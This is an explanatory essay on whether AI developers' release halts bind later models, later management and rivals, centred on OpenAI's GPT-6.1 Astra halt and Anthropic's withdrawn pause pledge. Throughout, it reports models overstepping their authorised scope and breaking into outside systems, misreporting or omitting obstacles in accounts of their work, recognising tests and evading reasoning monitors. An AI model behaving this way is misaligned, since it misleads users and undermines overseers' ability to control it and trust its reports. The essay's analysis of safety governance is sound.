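# Can an AI developer's decision to halt a model release bind its successors and competitors?

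## What a release halt is and what it would mean for one to bind

A release halt is an AI developer's decision not to make a particular model available outside the company, either temporarily or permanently. These decisions matter most at frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies test their models before release and sometimes hold one back because of the results. OpenAI, for example, halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that halts one model will soon have another, and in time it will have new managers and perhaps a new owner. Its rivals, meanwhile, took no part in the decision. Whether a halt binds these successors and competitors depends on how the developer made it and who can undo it.

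Developers set out their rules for halting a release in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### How a release gate works

A release gate is a point in development that a model may pass only after a set review of its capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company first tests what a model can do, during development and again before deployment. It tries to draw out the model's full abilities, because a weak test would understate the danger. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI chose these areas because it thinks each could plausibly lead to severe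 harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Staff then compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards or a stop. OpenAI has two in each area. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for instance by giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release.

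Developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs), monitor its behavior, and guard its parameters against theft. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges which safeguards a model needs and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders may supply evidence, but Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still do much of the testing internally.

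A model now faces more than one such gate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to each new stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news account of the document.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a model at this stage may not have finished its safety training, so the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. A central system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for real work outside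 the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. It first tests the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. In external deployment, customers also use the model, and some will try to misuse it. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds outside testers at this stage, and after release it investigates suspicious accounts.

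Strictly speaking, only a stop before external deployment is a release halt, but developers also stop models earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described one of these earlier stops. Employees had limited access to a model built for long-running tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

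The evidence for passing a gate may take the form of a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, defined safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and pointed to their use in other safety-critical industries. For example, a developer that claimed a model could not reach the internet from its training environment would have to present its evidence and address the ways the claim could be false. When evidence is thin, a developer using a safety case waits until it has made an argument for the model's safety, whereas one using only a capability threshold goes ahead unless tests find a danger.

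OpenAI called the safety case an aspiration and conceded that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Six weeks later it was using the term for a working requirement. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Such a case need not be as strong as one that an aviation regulator would accept, but OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November document.

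### GPT-6 Astra at the gate

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws still unknown to a program's makers) across many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

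On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Its written rule sounds more drastic, because in 2025 OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt on its own.

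By 1 September the evidence was stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

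In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra had refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitors would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also decided to restrict the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and to widen access for defensive work later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

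The release began on 3 September with some cybersecurity customers, and other paying customers were to follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reported that the broadly available version would review code for security flaws but refuse to write a demonstration exploit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the release, found that Astra had more control over its visible reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to.

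The release came twenty-seven days after the first warning. Reaching Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, had led to a delay, more safeguards and a narrower product. The company had also strengthened safeguards at lower levels, as its models approached High in biology in 2025 and with each launch after it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Crossing a threshold therefore usually triggers safeguards, and it stops a release only if the developer judges those safeguards inadequate. This may be a sensible way to handle a useful and dangerous product. It also means that a model at the Critical level can be on the market, depending on the developer's own judgement.

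### Capability thresholds and alignment tests

A model crosses a capability threshold when it is too good at something dangerous, and fails an alignment test when it does something its developers or users did not authorise, such as getting round a restriction or concealing a mistake. A model can do one without the other. OpenAI says Astra crossed the highest cyber threshold and was also the company's best-aligned model to date.

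OpenAI tested this with a "honeypot", a planted temptation. Earlier in the summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and watched whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra that OpenAI had rated only High, ran without its production safeguards and tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment. Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that the figures from these simulations do not describe normal use.

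The remedies also differ. If the only problem is that a model is too capable, the developer can limit who uses which functions without changing the model. A model that ignores limits is harder to release safely, because the safeguards for external deployment depend partly on the model's own good behaviour. The developer may have to retrain it.

A halt that follows a failed alignment test also rests on a less definite rule. OpenAI published its definition of Critical cyber capability in advance, but for alignment it weighs several kinds of evidence together, as its *How we measure alignment* explains: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of the model in training and internal use, and AI "auditors" that search for ways to make it misbehave. Each has gaps, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and a rare failure may never show up in the sample. OpenAI adds that evidence good enough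 for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

The reason for a halt affects whether it can constrain a later model. A written capability threshold still applies to the next model, at least until the company rewrites it. An adverse alignment result is a finding about one model, so if the next model passes when it is tested, the earlier failure is no reason to withhold it.

### Halting a release, pausing training and withdrawing a model

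News reports often use "pause" for several different acts. A release halt keeps a model from the public, but the developer can go on training it, and employees can use it, perhaps even to build its successor. A training pause stops work on models that may be months from release. OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. Just before releasing Astra on 3 September, OpenAI said that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so a company can launch a product while part of its training is paused.

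A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run exploited a faulty network setting and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

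Someone who wants to slow a developer down must choose which of these activities to stop. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory wait before internal use. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. Training could continue during the wait, because annawang argues that a ban on training the next version would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor, not the developer, could allow early use. No developer's current gate, as OpenAI describes its own, gives an outsider that authority.

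Withdrawal takes away a released model that people already use. Raj notes that OpenAI has systems for taking down models that it serves to customers. A developer can do this only while the model runs on computers under its control. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone may hold a copy, and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

### When a halt binds

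A halt binds a party if releasing the model would require a permission or incur a penalty that the party cannot remove itself. In most cases, that depends on who could lift the halt alone and what penalty would follow. For the delay to Astra, the published rules make it fairly clear that OpenAI's leadership could approve the release on the advice of its own staff, with oversight from its own board. The delay was real and, by the company's account, expensive, but by this test it did not bind OpenAI unless someone else could have refused permission.

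A developer may keep to a halt because it expects to lose trust or money by breaking it. Suppose a developer promises its hospital customers that it will hold back a new model until an outside laboratory has tested it. If it breaks the promise, it expects them to cancel contracts worth $200 million. It cannot stop them from leaving, so the penalty is real. But the customers could choose to stay, and if a rival's success later makes an early release worth $2 billion, the developer may release the model anyway and accept the loss.

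Inside a company, a rule binds only the people who can't change it. If a chief executive wants to launch a model and a safety committee has a veto, the veto binds her for as long as she can neither overrule the committee nor replace its members. It does not bind the shareholders if they can elect a new board and abolish the committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt releases, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Someone higher up can always change an internal rule, so it is useful to know how high up that person is.

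A company's board cannot lift a halt imposed by law. If a regulator orders a developer to withhold a model and can fine it $10 million for each day it disobeys, the developer must satisfy the regulator or win in court to have the order lifted. Much of what developers do when deciding whether to release a model is not required by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A company may have promised to keep those further practices, but it can revise a promise that is not legally binding.

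There are three kinds of successor, and the same halt can bind one and leave another free. The first is the developer's next model. The same people decide whether to release it, but a halt that names one model does not cover the next unless the rule behind the halt does. The second is later management. The company remains the same legal person and keeps its contracts and legal duties, but new managers may rewrite any policy their predecessors had the power to write. The third is a later owner. A buyer of the whole company acquires it with its obligations, but a buyer of only a model's parameters may take them without the seller's safety framework, unless the contract of sale or the law provides otherwise.

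A competitor inherits nothing from the developer that halted its release. It has its own model, managers and tests, and it never agreed to the first developer's rules, so no change to those rules can oblige it to wait. It may hold back because the halt has alerted it to a danger, or it may see an open market and hurry. Binding it would take an agreement that it has joined and cannot leave without a penalty, or a law that applies to both companies.

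## GPT-6.1 Astra, halted in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 through ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had dropped the plan because the model had fallen short of its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to improve on, had been on the market for less than four weeks.

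### What OpenAI found in its tests

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company halted GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay reliably enough within the scope of what a user had authorised and did not report accurately enough on its own work. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its actions. Mint reported in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* that the model would also rely on external tools when this was unsafe.

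The two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks a model to correct one figure in a company's payroll system. If the model also changes the tax settings but reports only the corrected figure, the user has no reason to check the settings, and the mistake may go unnoticed until payday.

GPT-6.1 Astra did, however, show less of what Jain called "model laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. In remarks that appeared in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said that a developer has to balance keeping a model within its scope against getting it to persist when it meets obstacles. For example, a lazy model gives up when it finds a file locked, while an overeager one looks for a way around the lock. OpenAI may have made GPT-6.1 Astra less willing to stop for permission by training it to be more persistent, but the company had yet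 to investigate the cause when it announced the halt.

OpenAI made little of the evidence public at the time. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not identify them, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* pointed out. The press accounts of Jain's remarks give no scores or pass mark. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet" the "extremely high bar" for models that OpenAI ships to users. That sounds like a narrow miss, but the headlines about a deceptive model suggest something more serious, and an outsider can't tell which is closer to the truth without the results.

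### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI withheld the finished model but kept its base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive phase of training, in which a system learns from a very large body of data. Developers then train the base model further to shape how it behaves. When OpenAI announced the halt, it already planned to use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Jain said the company would look for the root cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

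The halt also did not rule out internal use. ITPro reported that OpenAI had not said whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain said internal models also had to be safe, but reserved the "extremely high bar" for models that reach users.

### GPT-6.1 Sol, released the next day

OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference on 29 September. Sol is a cheaper line of models than Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol was the first of the 6.1 series to reach the public (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised nearly the intelligence of GPT-6 Astra for a fifth of the price per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge).

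OpenAI's own benchmark results largely supported the claim. GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of complex programming tasks in real codebases, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026). Sol came within 2.1 percentage points of Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which tests long sequences of work on a computer. OpenAI still recommended Astra for especially difficult scientific research.

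The halt on GPT-6.1 Astra was not necessarily a reason to hold up GPT-6.1 Sol, despite the shared version number, because OpenAI tested the models separately and their published results pointed in opposite directions. In tests under difficult conditions, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often than GPT-6 Sol to disclose that a search tool was not working, to obey explicit restrictions and to avoid unauthorised outcomes. These are close to the faults that Jain had described in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was therefore consistent in withholding Astra, which had got worse in these respects, and releasing Sol, which had improved. However, it compared GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6 Sol, then a week old, and an improvement over that model does not show that GPT-6.1 Sol met the standard GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet.

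The launch also reduced the commercial cost of the halt for OpenAI. The company could offer customers a new model that nearly equalled its flagship while still selling the flagship. On the same day, it introduced a faster, more expensive version of GPT-6 Astra. A developer with only one product would have had a much stronger commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra and fix it later.

### The training pauses and what ended them

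When OpenAI announced the halt, it had also paused training of its most capable models, for a different reason. That was its second such training pause in two months.

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems more strictly, expand its monitoring and raise the alignment standards for its models. It held back the larger training runs for longer. OpenAI described those runs as work on future versions of Astra, so this pause, unlike the September halt, directly delayed the flagship's successors. OpenAI itself wrote the safety and security requirements for restarting the largest run and decided when its systems met them.

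The second pause followed the chatbot incident of 20 September. According to Mint, OpenAI said the incident did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause also covered any use of the most capable models with software tools, and it ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had added its new network barriers. On 17 November, Bloomberg (2026) described training as having "only recently resumed", which is imprecise if OpenAI restarted everything on 1 October.

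After the second pause, OpenAI continued to train its frontier models without live internet access, a rule that also covers later models. It now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI can change both rules at any time, but until it does, any new model must meet them. The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra produced no published rule of this kind, and OpenAI attributed its stricter requirements to the Hugging Face attack.

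James Uthmeier, the attorney general of Florida, petitioned a state court to prevent OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, as Engadget reported in its account of the halt. If a court granted such an order, OpenAI could no longer end a pause based solely on its own judgment that its new safeguards worked.

### What rivals launched in the meantime

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the halt, and restricted access to it at first, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by 17 November, when OpenAI compared its new model with it.

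These launches suggest that the halt gave rivals no reason to wait, even though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had both called for slower development earlier in September. OpenAI had found a fault in one of its own models, and Google and Anthropic could learn little about their own models from it. The launches should not be treated as a response to the halt, because Google could hardly have prepared a frontier model in two days and companies usually plan such releases well in advance.

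Both companies also had money at stake. By mid-November Anthropic was days away from listing its shares, and OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after postponing its listing until 2027, according to Bloomberg. OpenAI's framework contains a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its requirements because of what rivals do.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and its system card

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after halting GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. It also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about a twentieth of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were closer on other measures. The newsletter writer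 thezvi, who reviews AI developers' safety documents, noted that they were about even on a general capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI.

On the same day, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a document describing how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it applied. OpenAI again placed the model at the Critical level in cybersecurity and at High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level in AI self-improvement, and the company responded with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. It planned to give the version with the fewest restrictions on cyber work only to a small group of separately approved users.

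The alignment results matter more for a comparison with the September halt. In passages thezvi quotes from the card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that imitate long practical tasks. But both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

For example, a user might ask a model to check that a program works with five databases. If the model cannot connect to one of them, it might check the other four and report that the program works. The report would be accurate for those four, but the user would believe that the model had checked all five. OpenAI's card has a section titled "Blocker Deception", which probably refers to behaviour like this, since programmers call an obstacle that holds up their work a blocker.

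The fault is close to one of the two grounds on which OpenAI had halted GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain described as how the model "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done", but it may be a milder version. According to the press reports, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave a wrong account of what it had and hadn't done, while OpenAI's summary for GPT-6.2 Astra describes omissions. Either can mislead a user who relies on the model's report, and how much worse one is than the other depends on how often it happens and what the model conceals.

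Indirect evidence suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the other ground, staying within scope. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two safety evaluations, and Jain's explanation suggests that at least one of them concerned scope. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If OpenAI used comparable tests for both comparisons, GPT-6.2 Astra probably reversed much of the decline.

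Some other findings make the alignment scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work, so its scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour than those of a model that can't tell the difference. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and tasks more demanding with each generation. But GPT-6 Astra was already good at recognising tests, so its scores are open to the same doubt, and similar scores don't show that the newer model behaves worse.

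GPT-6 Astra is also an imperfect baseline, because a new model that only matches it may share its faults. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, Mint reported. The institute stressed that no real system was attacked. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its best-aligned model when preparing to release it.

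### Did the halt reach GPT-6.2 Astra?

One reading of these events is that the release gate worked. OpenAI found a fault before it could harm any customer, gave up a planned launch, set out to find the cause and later released a model that performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If the fault was the reason for the halt, OpenAI should be free to sell a repaired model. OpenAI took this view on 18 November, when it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". By this account, OpenAI had only delayed its next flagship, although news reports had said that it "scrapped" or "cancelled" the model.

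The opposite reading is that the halt applied to a version name and that no fixed standard passed to the next version. To show that GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, OpenAI would have to compare the two models' results and state the pass mark. In September, Jain gave no pass mark that anyone could apply in November. At launch, OpenAI highlighted comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, both in its announcement and in the findings at the head of the system card. For the Sol line, however, the announcement compared the new model with GPT-6.1 Sol, which was already available to the public.

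The relation between the two Astra models is also unclear. Jain said that OpenAI would reuse the base model, so GPT-6.2 Astra was quite likely built on it. But Jain was describing a plan, weeks before the release, and did not name the model that would follow. If the two share a base model, OpenAI may have repaired GPT-6.1 Astra and renamed it. If they don't, GPT-6.2 Astra is a different model that never had the original fault, and its results are little evidence of whether OpenAI found the cause.

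Invented figures show why a pass mark matters. Suppose GPT-6 Astra gave a misleading report in 2 of every 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra in 8 and GPT-6.2 Astra in 3. Both later models would be worse than GPT-6 Astra, but a developer with a pass mark of 5 or fewer would be right to halt GPT-6.1 Astra and release GPT-6.2 Astra. If the figure were 4 for both later models, no single pass mark could justify both decisions, and OpenAI would have to point to some other improvement or admit that it had lowered its standard. What OpenAI highlighted about the two models is consistent with either case.

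The first reading may well be right about the quality of the model. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra at length, reported unfavorable results, and had shown in September that it was willing to give up a launch date. But the second reading is better on whether the halt bound OpenAI. The company could release GPT-6.2 Astra without lifting the halt, because the halt had never covered it. OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra unreleased permanently and still sell a successor with a partly similar fault. No outside body had to agree that the fault was small enough, and OpenAI had made no promise about later versions that the release could have broken.

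The halt did cause a delay. OpenAI had meant to release a new Astra in October but released one on 17 November, so its customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended October date.

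## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal in February 2026

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it made no promise about later models. Anthropic had made such a promise in September 2023, when it pledged to stop training or releasing new models whenever their abilities ran ahead of its safeguards. The pledge covered every future model. Anthropic made exceptions to it while it was in force and withdrew it in February 2026.

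### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the pledge in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Higher levels required tighter security and stricter controls on use. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet the safety requirements for a level in time. Scaling meant making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better methods.

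To know when to stop, Anthropic said it would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units without a warning would be tested again at 396, still below the dangerous level.

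After a warning, Anthropic would continue training only if the safeguards for the next level were ready. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If it decided the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

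Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, it called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

Anthropic wrote the pledge to apply mostly regardless of what rivals did. It measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, so that a rival's dangerous model could not make Anthropic's look harmless by comparison. In a footnote, Anthropic said the aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The policy had one emergency exception. If, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments. When it announced the policy, Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt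 similar rules and that competition would then produce a "race to the top".

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, kept the pledge but relaxed the testing rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic's explanation for the changes, that a tight schedule had produced rushed tests, is plausible, and it judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, but it was relaxing requirements that it had itself missed.

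In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped another promise, to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below.

Version 2.2 followed two months later and was the last before the rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company to pause training if a new model matched the capabilities of one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. For a model already in use, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its parameters if the problem was security. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to do either.

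Version 2.2 also had a competitor clause, again in a footnote. It said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total danger. If it did so, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic had rejected similar reasoning in 2023, when it wrote that the danger of other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

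### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still presents the industry-wide recommendations as the way to keep catastrophic risk low, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

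The effect is clearest for a capability that appears in both versions, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 2.2 required a model with this ability to have at least enough security to prevent a hostile state from stealing its parameters. Version 3.0 recommends comparable security for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings. These measures may reduce the risk considerably, but none requires the company to wait until its security could stop a hostile state.

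Anthropic also introduced two kinds of public document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set goals for safety work, and the company will grade its own progress towards them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a "highly capable" model (one with the two-years-in-one ability), at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewer can criticise a decision to go ahead but cannot stop it.

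Two promises to delay remain in an appendix, both about highly capable models. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay if necessary. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

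These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors each expect to have a highly capable model within three months, and only one of the competitors can show that its safeguards are strong. Anthropic would have no significant lead, and not all of its competitors would be safe, so its promises would not require it to delay. It would also face the most pressure to hurry in this situation.

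The policy does not define a significant lead, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. A competitor can therefore release Anthropic from its promise by catching up, and Anthropic decides when that has happened.

Anthropic gave up its duty to pause but could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in April it added a sentence to make this clear. The headline of the newsletter Transformer's report, *The end of voluntary pauses*, therefore slightly overstates the change.

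### Who can rewrite the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. Since 2023, the board of directors has had the final say, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic must list the changes and publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to observe a waiting period or get any outsider's consent.

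The old pledge therefore bound Anthropic's staff, including its chief executive, who could not amend the policy alone, but not its board, which could have ended any pause by changing the rule that required it. The board changed the rule before any pause began. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported that the company was replacing self-imposed guardrails with a nonbinding framework, but the old guardrails had not bound the board either.

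Version 3.0 added one restraint. Both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it themselves. This gives the Trust a veto over such decisions, but the veto exists only in the policy, and the board can delete it after consulting the Trust, even if the Trust objects.

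Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months, and it still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but where the law's requirements differ from the policy, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents.

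### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government announces that it will not pay for flood defences on a flood plain because it does not want people to build houses there. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the defences. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build.

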